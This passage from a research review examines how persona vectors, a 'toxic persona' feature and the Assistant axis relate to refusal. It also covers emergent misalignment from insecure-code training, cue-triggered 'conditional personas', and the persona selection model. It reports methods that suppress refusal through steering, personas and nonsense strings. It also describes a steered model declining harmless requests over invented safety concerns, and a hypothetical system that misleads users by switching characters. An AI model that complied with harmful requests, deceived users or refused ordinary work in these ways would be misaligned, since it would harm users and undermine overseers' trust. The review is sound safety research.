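Llama is also the model whose refusals seemed to depend on the broadest moral content in the patching experiments. This is compatible with its mistakes about sensitive text in the translation task, because the patching experiments used pairs in which one request was harmful, and a model can respond to the morality of such requests while making other mistakes in translation. A model may therefore refuse for different reasons on different occasions, so a result about its refusals of harmful requests may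 not apply to all its refusals.

Refusal in these models depends partly on a concept, but that concept is often narrow, and how narrow varies by model. If further training changed the models' concept of unfairness but not their concept of harm, present evidence suggests that Olmo 3's moral verdicts would probably shift while its refusals stayed much the same, whereas in Llama both might shift. A refusal that depends on a stray word or leftover phrasing might survive a change in either concept.

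## How are character traits represented, and do they govern refusal?

Whether a model refuses can depend on which character is speaking as well as on what the user asks, as with the poisoner in the crime novel. To find out whether refusal depends on the character's traits, researchers first have to find those traits in the model's activations. They mostly use *persona vectors*, which are directions that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

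### How researchers extract a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues describe it and adapt it to base models in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). The method starts from a plain-language description of the trait. The model answers the same questions under two instructions, one to show the trait and one to avoid it. For the trait "evil", one question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and an answer that shows the trait is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail on either. The persona vector at a given layer is another difference of means, this time between replies that show the trait and replies that show its opposite.

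The harm directions in earlier sections mostly came from the user's request. A persona vector comes from the model's own reply, so it should capture something about the speaker.

Adding the vector makes a model show the trait. Chen and colleagues found that training moves models along the same directions, so the vectors capture more than the effect of an instruction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) summarise this finding in *The Assistant Axis*, saying that post-training shapes a model's character by pushing it along these directions, often in unexpected ways. Developers can therefore use a vector found with prompts to monitor later training and to filter out training data that would push the model towards a bad trait.

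If an instruction to flatter and training on flattering text both shift the activations in the same direction, the model probably doesn't have a separate mechanism for each cause. But that direction might only be a last step that different causes share in producing the same kind of text. The same problem came up with the refusal direction.

### The same directions describe other people

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether the trait directions already exist before a model becomes an assistant. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a person with the trait and had the model continue the text. For example, they wrote that someone called Alex intends to cause harm, and the model continued a passage about what Alex would do on finding a wallet. They tested four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) on 17 versions of Olmo 3 7B saved during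 pre-training.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had barely begun to work by the end of pre-training. Vectors from these early versions of the model also steered the finished assistant, so a direction the model learned for describing Alex could change how the Assistant behaved.

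The direction doesn't depend on one kind of writing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, and tested each vector on all three kinds of text. In dialogues, the average score for evil was 1.3 out of 100 without steering. The vector from dialogues raised it by 18.8 points, the one from character descriptions by 21.5 and the one from stories by 25.5.

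This is good evidence that post-training reuses general concepts of traits when it builds the Assistant. Four traits are too few to support Moskvoretskii and colleagues' stronger conclusion that pre-training sets the persona while post-training "only tunes its volume", especially as their own replication found an exception. In Apertus 8B, another open model, evil vectors extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pre-training had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

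The directions also changed during pre-training. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, although they could already steer the finished Olmo model. The content of the traits changed too. The researchers sorted the evil texts by motive and found that cruelty for pleasure became more common early in pre-training, while harm out of wounded pride or idealism stayed rare. "Evil" in these models is therefore a mixture of narrower ideas that shifts as the model learns.

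### The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

An experiment at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion by starting instead with a change in behaviour and looking for its cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why training GPT-4o on narrowly bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice about cars, can make it malicious in general. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's pre-training data. They then picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after the bad training and steered the model with each one.

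Of the ten features that stood out, the one with the strongest control over malicious behaviour was what Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the badly trained models behave better. The increase in this feature also separated all the malicious models from the others in the study.

To find out what the feature represents, the researchers looked at the ordinary text that activates it most. Much of this text quoted morally questionable characters. The feature also activated strongly when users tried to get around the model's safety training by having it adopt a persona. So the same feature is active when GPT-4o processes the words of morally questionable characters and when it behaves like them.

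The other nine features show that malicious behaviour has several components. They include features for sarcastic advice, satire in reported speech, sarcasm in fiction, understatement and scathing reviews, all of which are active on ordinary documents. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while the satire feature did cause factual errors. A developer who treats "evil" as one trait would be combining several concepts that the model represents partly separately.

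The design somewhat favoured this result, because an autoencoder trained on pre-training data misses anything that post-training built from scratch. Still, the features it found were enough to produce and suppress the behaviour, which is stronger evidence of reuse than their activity alone would be.

### The Assistant axis

Lu and colleagues applied the approach to whole characters. They asked three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and consultant. In each role, the models answered 240 questions under five instructions. The average activation over the replies that stayed in character gave the role's vector.

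The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The leading direction was much the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters lay towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and analysts towards the other. The models' default replies as the Assistant lay almost at the extreme of the second end, but nearer the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant axis* more directly:

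a = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

The axis has some meaning before post-training. When Lu and colleagues added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and had them complete the phrase "My job is to", the completions shifted towards supportive professions such as therapist and consultant and away from religious callings. They infer that the Assistant largely inherits from helpful human characters in the pre-training text and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, later.

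They had extracted the axis from the post-trained models, though, so the steering shows only that the base models respond sensibly to it. In a more direct test, they fed the role-players' replies to the base version of Gemma and repeated the analysis on its activations. The main directions were nearly identical, so the base model distinguished the characters along the same lines as the model that had played them, even though it was only reading their replies.

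Together, these experiments make it likely that a trait of the Assistant draws on the concept the model uses to describe that trait in others. If so, changing what the model counts as cruelty in a fictional character, for example, could also change how the Assistant behaves. But none of the experiments tested this.

### A style or a value?

A direction could be used to detect and produce a trait without being a value. It might control only how text sounds, so that adding the evil direction would make the model sound like a villain without changing its preferences. Some evidence fits this reading. Wang and colleagues note that many of their features mark properties of long passages, and that steering with the toxic persona feature produced the style of a "comically evil character". Similarly, a steered model might talk more generously in a game without playing more generously, which would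 be a change in style. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that rhetoric and strategy diverged when researchers steered Qwen2.5 7B in strategic games.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested how far persona vectors could move 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, comparing each trait's score without steering to its score at the strongest steering used. Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy rose the most. In Qwen3 8B, scores rose by an average of about 21 points for general personality traits and under 4 points for nine traits of a good worker, such as being resourceful, collaborative and ethical.

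Both models already showed all nine worker traits strongly, so their scores had little room to rise. *PERSONA* (2026) reports the same ceiling for dependability. The results therefore don't establish that persona vectors control only departures from the Assistant's character and not the character itself. Testing whether a direction supports a default trait would require subtracting it, and Zeng and colleagues only added vectors.

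The results for evil show that a failed extraction doesn't prove that a model has no representation of a trait. GPT-OSS-20B refused to write the evil examples, so the standard method had nothing to average. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the model worked on the original, although some refusals still appeared in the original's written reasoning.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) tested directions for the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists use to describe personality. The directions were useful for detecting traits but unreliable for steering, and explicit descriptions of a personality in the prompt consistently overrode them.

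There is also a mathematical reason for caution. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) considers steering that is weak enough for its effect on the output to be roughly proportional to its strength:

o(x, v, α) ≈ o₀(x) + α J v

Here o₀(x) is the output without steering, v is the vector, α is its strength, and the matrix J describes how the later layers turn small changes in the activation into changes in the output. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that J v₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ steer identically. For example, if the later layers respond only to the first two of a vector's three numbers, then (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 7) have the same effect on the output, although their cosine similarity is 0.58. Successful steering therefore doesn't identify the direction the model itself uses for a trait. This may partly explain why the early Olmo vectors worked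 despite pointing so far from the final ones.

The best evidence against the style reading comes from choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, repeatedly offered Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B two tasks and recorded which one the model carried out. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers the task. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the utility from the activation x at the end of the request:

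predicted utility = w · x + b

The vector w is their *preference vector*, and b is a constant. On tasks left out of the fitting, predicted and actual utilities correlated at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. Adding the vector to the words of one task and subtracting it from the words of the other made Gemma choose the first task about 1% or about 99% of the time, depending on the sign. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. An intervention that only altered the tone of the text would be unlikely to shift choices this much.

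The vector's readings for different tasks depend on which character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful tasks and 500 harmless versions of them, each with a reply that carried out the task, and compared the readings at the end of the reply. When Gemma was the default Assistant, readings were 4.52 lower on average for the harmful tasks than for the harmless ones. They were 1.15 higher when a prompt told Gemma to be an evil character. A separate text-analysis model, fitted to the same utilities, showed no reversal, so the wording of the conversation alone probably doesn't explain it.

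This pattern is close to what we would expect if the character held the value. Gemma seems to represent whether a task is good by the current speaker's standards in a way that is partly shared across characters, and the character determines which tasks count as good. The representation is far from fully shared, though. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's. The Assistant's preference vector predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, which is better than copying the Assistant's preferences but still weak.

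Qwen, the larger model, also behaved differently. The difference between harmful and harmless tasks shrank under the evil prompt but didn't reverse, and steering had no comparable effect on its choices. In a version of Qwen that training had turned into a sadist, neither character's preference vector predicted the other's preferences. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may compress several characters' preferences into a common space that larger models don't need. If they are right, results from small models may exaggerate how much characters share.

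Emotions may follow the same pattern as traits. Gilg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues that found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The directions came from stories the model had written about those emotions, and they influenced what it wrote elsewhere.

### Characters and harmful requests

Lu and colleagues prompted the three models to play someone likely to help with harmful requests. The models then gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the questions alone. Some of this increase may come from obeying the prompt, which practically asks for a harmful answer. But steering the models towards the Assistant end of the axis substantially reduced harmful answers under the same prompts.

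The models mostly did this without refusing. For example, when the prompt cast Llama as an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, the steered model suggested boycotting them and reporting them to regulators. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The Assistant's character therefore seems to support a broader aversion to harm, and refusal is one expression of it.

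Whether a model gives harmful answers in character depends on what the character is like, not only on how far it is from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a role in one turn and sent a harmful request in the next. The further the first reply lay from the Assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, and demons gave more harmful answers. One would expect this if the model's answers drew on its concept of the character.

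At least one trait, conscientiousness, doesn't fit this account. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compares personality directions with the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B and finds that conscientiousness points most strongly away from refusal, though a conscientious person ought to be less willing to help a poisoner. Perhaps the model's version of conscientiousness is mostly diligence in completing tasks. If so, character does influence refusal, but through a concept that differs from the ordinary one. Or perhaps the direction affects refusal in a way that has little to do with character. The paper also warns that its geometric account may be specific to this model.

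### A compliant persona can suppress refusal

Zhong and Li tested the link between persona and refusal most directly. They extracted a vector for a compliant persona and added it while two models responded to 313 harmful requests. They then tried to undo its effect by removing the component of the activations along that vector. For comparison, they removed the component along a random direction. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused.

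| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, then persona component removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, then persona component removed at a later layer | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, then random component removed at that later layer | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li emphasise Llama's return to 97%, but that figure is the least informative about how the persona suppresses refusal. Removing a component immediately after adding to it cancels the addition exactly, whatever the vector represents:

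(x + αv) − [(x + αv) · v̂] v̂ = x − (x · v̂) v̂

The right-hand side doesn't contain α, so adding the persona has no effect. The procedure only ablates whatever the model already had along that line. Refusal stayed at its usual level, which suggests that these models don't need the persona component at that layer to refuse.

Removal at the later layer is a better test because the addition can first affect the layers in between. It restored most of Llama's refusals, while removing a random component restored none. Removal at a still later layer restored refusals to only about 50%. The persona therefore seems to affect refusal within a narrow band of late layers.

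Zhong and Li argue that the model still computes that it should refuse, but the persona then prevents it from expressing this. As evidence, they report that also adding the refusal direction before the persona didn't bring Llama's refusals back, whereas adding it afterwards restored up to 65.5%. This fits their account, but they acknowledge that the early addition may have caused a separate failure, so the order of events is less certain than the suppression itself.

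More than half of Llama's replies to harmful requests were degenerate, but all 50 of its replies to harmless requests stayed coherent. The intervention therefore didn't damage the model's writing in general, but it also didn't simply make the model willing to help with harmful requests.

The larger doubt is whether the vector represents a persona at all. Zhong and Li defined it by contrasting instructions to give full and direct answers with instructions to withhold information, deflect or refuse. The difference of means between those two groups should contain a good deal of information about refusing. The vector's low cosine with the usual refusal direction doesn't rule this out. The vector is also nearly orthogonal to the Assistant axis, with cosines of 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, so it doesn't simply move the model away from being the Assistant.

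Zhong and Li defend the character reading by separately testing traits such as hostile and patient. Opposite traits shifted the replies' hostility and emotional attunement by roughly equal amounts in opposite directions, which they take as evidence that the vectors capture dispositions beyond surface style. But a model scored these qualities from the text of the replies, and vectors that controlled only style would also change the scores.

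Gilg and colleagues found a similar effect with a vector they derived without using instructions to refuse. Pushing Gemma along its preference vector raised its compliance with a set of harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Pushing it the other way made the model decline harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns. They had fitted the vector to choices between tasks, including harmful ones, so it may still partly reflect the model's reluctance to do those tasks. Even so, the result makes it more plausible that refusal is connected to a general representation of what the speaker favours.

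Changing how a model represents the speaker can override refusal, at least in a few open models. It is less clear how much an ordinary refusal depends on that representation, because the experimenters chose the vectors and their strength. Interchange patching could measure this by giving a model the same harmful request twice, once as the Assistant and once as a character who would help, and copying only the persona part of the difference from one run into the other. If that changed refusal nearly as much as copying the whole activation, refusal would depend mainly on the character. A small effect would mean that the Assistant's character and its refusals are largely separate products of the same training.

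## Do the values belong to a character the model simulates?

Researchers can suppress a model's refusals by adding a compliant persona. A stronger claim is that an assistant's values belong to a character even when no one adds a persona. On this view, training a model to be honest mainly teaches it that the Assistant is an honest character.

### Training as evidence about the Assistant

To continue a message well, a base model needs to make guesses about its writer, much as a reader does. The essay *LLMs roleplay characters* gives the example of a message that moves Tuesday's board meeting to Thursday and asks everyone to read the quarterly figures beforehand. A reader can guess that an executive's assistant wrote it, that the writer wants a short meeting, and perhaps that something in the marketing budget looks odd.

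Marks and colleagues do not claim to be the first to apply this idea to chat assistants. Among others, they credit Jacob Andreas, who in 2022 described language models as models of the agents who produce text, and the pseudonymous writer janus, who described them as simulators the same year. Murray Shanahan and colleagues wrote about chatbots as role play in 2023. In 2025 another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, discussed how little defined the Assistant when developers first asked models to play it.

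In February 2026, Marks and colleagues gave the idea a name, the *persona selection model*, and stated it more explicitly. Pre-training teaches a language model a range of characters, some more probable than others. Post-training then provides evidence about one character, the Assistant. Each training example pairs a user's message x with a reply y. Characters who would have given that reply become more probable, and characters who wouldn't have become less so:

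P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

P(c) is the probability that the Assistant is character c before the example, and P(y | x, c) is the probability that such a character would give reply y to input x. One then predicts what an assistant will do by asking what the Assistant, as the trained model represents it, would do.

After training, the model can still portray a range of characters, and the text of a conversation can change how likely each one is. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant has one consistent personality, that the model always portrays it well, or that the character explains everything an assistant does.

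The account helps explain odd cases of generalisation. In one, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it also began to give the number of US states as 38. The two have no obvious connection, except that a person who used those names would probably have lived in the nineteenth century.

### From insecure code to malice

The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and received code with a security flaw they hadn't requested and weren't told about. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*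 (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, and in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

They also trained a model on the same code, but changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the persona selection model explains both results. Suppose the Assistant could be a careful, well-meaning programmer, a careless one or a malicious one.

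| Character | Probability before training | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | Probability after one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| Careless | 9% | 20% | 51% | 36% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 23% | 63% |

For the malicious character, the first example gives 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The products for the three characters add up to 0.035, so its probability is now 0.008 / 0.035, or 23%. After the second example, it is the most probable of the three characters. A malicious character would also recommend crimes, which is why the change shows up outside programming.

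Now suppose the user asks for the flaw. All three characters might comply 90% of the time. Every product then shrinks by the same factor, so the probabilities stay at 90%, 9% and 1%, and the reply is no longer evidence of malice. Developers use this effect deliberately in *inoculation prompting*, where they reword the training prompts so that an unwanted behaviour becomes an acceptable response. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

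A commenter on their essay objected that the persona selection model could have explained the opposite result just as well. Careless programmers write much more insecure code than malicious ones do, so if the trained model had stayed benign, one could have said that it inferred carelessness. The table partly supports this objection, since carelessness is the best explanation after one example. It becomes a worse explanation as flaws accumulate, because a careless programmer gets some programs right, and the assistant in this dataset never does. But someone who favored the carelessness explanation could have chosen other numbers for the table. Surprising predictions made in advance would be better evidence than explanations of known results.

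Taken literally, the calculation also overstates the effect of training. It would make the malicious character practically certain after 6,000 examples, yet most of the trained model's answers were not misaligned. Perhaps much of the probability goes to a fourth character who is harmful only in code, or perhaps training only loosely resembles this kind of inference. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning simply conditions a predictive model on new evidence.

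### Looking for the character inside the network

If training selects a character that the model had already learned, researchers should find traces of that character in the model's earlier training text. The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o was one such trace. Wang and colleagues also found that misaligned reasoning models occasionally described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

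Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the search to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Training on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas people use to get around safety training, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that had this effect and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

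Nadaf looked for the character in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful training. The model wrote a reply under a neutral instruction, then processed that reply twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the words were identical, the difference in activations should reflect how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf summarised these differences as four directions for each of four subjects, including code and sport. The subspaces spanned by each subject's directions overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

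Nadaf next trained the model on harmful data while removing this subspace from its activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. But the removal also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, giving bad advice, so the absence of broader effects isn't surprising. Adding the subspace to the original model avoids that problem, and it produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This result shows that representing a reckless speaker is enough to cause misalignment, though harmful training might still work in some other way.

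The contrast between malicious and educational code was also weak in this model. At the first step of training, insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with an educational explanation. The difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared, and ordinary chat data had a larger effect than either. By the end of training, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the insecure version. If the models were inferring the speaker's intentions, the insecure version should have produced more misaligned answers. The comparison is uncertain at these low rates, and the model is probably much smaller than the one Betley and colleagues used.

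### An explanation without a character

Broad misalignment could instead be a side effect of how training changes a network. Nadaf calls this the *accumulation account*. Training strengthens whatever helps produce the bad code, and some of what it strengthens also influences other behaviour. For instance, if one mechanism promotes caution in both programming and medical advice, weakening it to produce bad code would also make the medical advice worse. This explanation doesn't require the network to represent a person who writes bad code.

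The two explanations lead to different predictions about spreading a fixed amount of bad data over several subjects. Someone who gives harmful advice in four fields is more likely to be malicious than someone who does so in one, so the character account predicts more misalignment. On the accumulation account, having less data for each subject could dilute the effect. Nadaf found that spreading the data increased misalignment, and that it produced more misalignment than mechanically combining models that had each learned one subject. This is some of the better evidence for the character account, although it comes from a single model.

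Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, defend an explanation based on similarity. Using activations from a model before its harmful training, they averaged those for the prompts in the training data and measured how far each of 822 other prompts lay from that average. After the training, they scored the model's answers to the 822 prompts for evil. Prompts further from the training data tended to produce less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer for each combination, but the correlation was also clear at many other layers.

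They then used four models and a larger set of unfiltered prompts to compare harmful training with two ways of giving a model an evil persona without training.

| Source of the behaviour | Average correlation between distance and evil | Range over the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 |
| An instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.66 to 0.69 |
| Eight examples of evil replies | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.77 |

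Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't the adoption of a general evil persona. The average correlations support this conclusion, but their range weakens the contrast between the training and an instruction to be evil. In Olmo 3.1, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 with the training.

The comparison counts against a complete change of character that would show equally in every answer, but the persona selection model doesn't require such a change. It only requires that training make some characters more probable, and it allows the context to raise or lower those probabilities again. A malicious character might then appear mainly in conversations that resemble the training data. Similarity to the training data is also better at predicting where misbehaviour will occur than at explaining its content. A model that learned to insert security flaws could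 have given incompetent answers to similar prompts, and similarity alone doesn't explain why it recommended crimes instead.

Other findings by Li and colleagues fit the character account less well. When they kept the content of the training examples but changed the format, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. If the model were simulating a character, one would expect the same bad advice to reveal the same sort of adviser in either format. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question also changed how evil the answers were, with an average spread of 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, even though the tokens gave no information about anybody's character. Distance from the training data didn't predict these changes, but a direction fitted to the models' earlier answers predicted them moderately well, with correlations of 0.53 to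 0.75.

### Misalignment that returns with the right cue

Later tests complicate the support that inoculation prompting gave the character account. That support had looked strong because changing only the apparent reason for a reply changed what the model learned from it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the educational version of the insecure code, which had seemed to leave models benign. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers when the questions contained cues from the training prompts.

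The same happened with other methods of preventing emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user reported being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when the code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of ordinary questions. When it was told to format its answer as a Python string, the figure was 25%.

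The fish result is compatible with inference about a character, since the training data described an assistant who was dangerous only around fish. The results for inoculation prompts are harder to explain this way. A model trained with an inoculation prompt became misaligned again when it received that prompt, harmless instructions of a similar form, or even instructions with the opposite meaning. Yet an instruction to behave well should be evidence for a better-behaved Assistant. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts that bring back more of the suppressed behaviour also produce activations closer to those of the inoculation context. The trigger therefore seems to work partly by resemblance, as in Li and colleagues' explanation.

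Dubiński and colleagues say such models have "conditional personas". In this report's terms, such a model would combine a character-held value with a free-standing switch. Its malicious behavior resembles a character's because it includes kinds of harm absent from the training data. The trigger can be a superficial cue, such as the format of the answer, that has no bearing on whether malice is appropriate.

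Inoculation still helps, because it often removes misalignment from ordinary conversations and makes it less common when the cue is present. The remaining misalignment was generally lower when the training replies came from the model itself or included written reasoning. Those conditions are closer to how AI companies use the method, so the problem may be smaller in practice than in the experiments.

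### A simulator, a router or an agent behind the mask

Even if training mostly works by selecting a character, something else could influence what the model does. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* analyses three common alignment techniques and argues that the effect of each depends on how much of the model's behaviour the persona explains. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the persona explains all of it, which they call the question of whether their account is exhaustive.

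One extreme is called the operating system view. It holds that the network simulates characters and has no aims of its own, just as the laws of physics have no aims for the people who obey them. Any goal the assistant pursues belongs to the Assistant character. This view allows for simple additions, such as the learned content filter mentioned earlier, as long as they don't amount to a new agent.

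The router view adds a mechanism that chooses among characters. A network trained to keep users engaged might learn to estimate how bored the user is and switch personalities when boredom seems likely. The system as a whole would behave as if it wanted to keep the user talking, although none of its characters wants this. Marks and colleagues also imagine a model that must deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray a character who lies about them, or switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case the system misleads the user although no character is lying, so a researcher who checked the characters for dishonesty would find none. The models with conditional personas come close to this description because a cue determines which character appears, but nothing suggests that their switching serves a goal.

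At the other extreme, the network itself might be an agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. People often depict such a network as a shoggoth, a tentacled alien creature, holding up a friendly mask. Its aims could be unlike those of any human or fictional character, and it might stop playing the Assistant in an unfamiliar situation. The Assistant's apparent values would then be poor evidence of what the system will do.

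Marks and colleagues give two main reasons for expecting characters to explain most of an assistant's behaviour. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has. A network that already simulates people can also easily produce the replies that developers reward by portraying a helpful character. They compare this reuse of existing abilities to the way evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

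Both reasons could weaken as post-training grows. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour with no character to build on. Post-training also creates some new representations. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which these made up under 1% of the features, but add that such features often concern refusal, among other things. A small share of new features could therefore matter a great deal for refusal, the value that researchers have studied most.

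The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that concepts such as "helpful" and "harmless" correspond to something real in the space of personas, and that training can select for them fairly easily. But it argues that persona theory is an incomplete account of both present and later systems, and that relying on it to make a superintelligent system safe is risky. This criticism is compatible with Marks and colleagues' uncertainty about future models, though they report that they did not find the account less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

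The persona selection model is also hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute almost any odd behaviour to a poor portrayal of the character. Researchers have used automated search to find near-nonsense strings that make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suggest that these strings disrupt the simulation, much as getting an author drunk might change what a character does, and doubt that they make a compliant Assistant more plausible. If this explanation is right, at least some failures to refuse come from outside the character, and knowing the Assistant's values wouldn't be enough to predict them.

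### What the coin toss can show

The coin-toss test described at the beginning was meant to observe values when the Assistant isn't speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the coin result that led to its preferred task when continuing a user's text, while its base model usually stayed near 50%.

A fair coin flip doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so a pure predictor of text should have stayed near 50% too. Post-training must therefore have changed more than the Assistant's own lines. This counts against the strictest version of the operating system view, in which the trained model is still only a predictor and the Assistant's preferences affect only what the Assistant writes.

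An agent separate from the Assistant character but with similar preferences could explain the result, but Marks and colleagues offer two explanations that don't require one. The Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, including the user. Or the model may have learned to write stories in which events tend to go the way the Assistant would like.

The result may also partly reflect a simpler mechanism, in which post-training taught the model to avoid harmful text whoever is writing. One of the unwanted tasks, the program for poisoning a city's water, would lead to such text. Marks and colleagues report a related case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the start of a document about making a biological weapon, without any dialogue format. An aversion to harmful text stored separately from any character could produce this behavior. The test's fifty variants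 came from only five preferred and five dispreferred tasks, so they provide little evidence about preferences between harmless tasks.

Two changes to the test would make it more informative. Experimenters could offer a choice between harmless tasks that the model likes to different degrees, so that avoidance of harmful text wouldn't affect the result. They could also describe the Assistant in the conversation as having different preferences. If the predicted coin tosses changed to match the new description, the preference would belong to the character. If they stayed the same, it would more likely belong to the network or to a switch. Gilg and colleagues have already measured how 15 persona descriptions change Gemma 3 27B's preferences over 500 tasks, so suitable descriptions exist for at least one model.

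Behaviour outside conversations provides some evidence against a hidden agent with its own aims behind the character. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a programming file instead of writing a poem. A hidden agent might pursue its aims in such text, but the researchers typically saw no more sign of coherent goals there than in a base model. This is weak evidence about an agent with a reason to stay hidden, but somewhat better evidence that no such agent is generally active.

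### A character-held value depends on two concepts

Whatever else influences an assistant, a value that belongs to its character depends both on the model's concept of the Assistant and on the concept that the model uses to state the value. When the would-be poisoner asks for help, the latter is the concept of harm. The persona selection model combines them as follows:

P(refusal) = Σ P(c | conversation) · P(refusal | c, the request as the model represents it)

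The sum runs over the characters c that the Assistant might be. Suppose there are two, one who refuses harmful requests 98% of the time and one who never refuses anything. If the first has probability 95%, the model refuses the poisoner 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 93% of the time. Harmful training might reduce that character's probability to 60%, which would lower refusals to 59% without changing what the model represents as harmful. Alternatively, the model might come to represent the poison as harmless, so that the first character refuses only 2% of the time. Refusals would then fall to about 2%, although the Assistant would be as averse to harm as before.

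Emergent misalignment looks like a change of the first kind. A model that had lost its concept of harm would give harmful answers only by accident, but these models recommend crimes and praise dictators often enough to suggest that they still represent harm and now favour it. The reversed preferences of Gemma's evil character fit this pattern.

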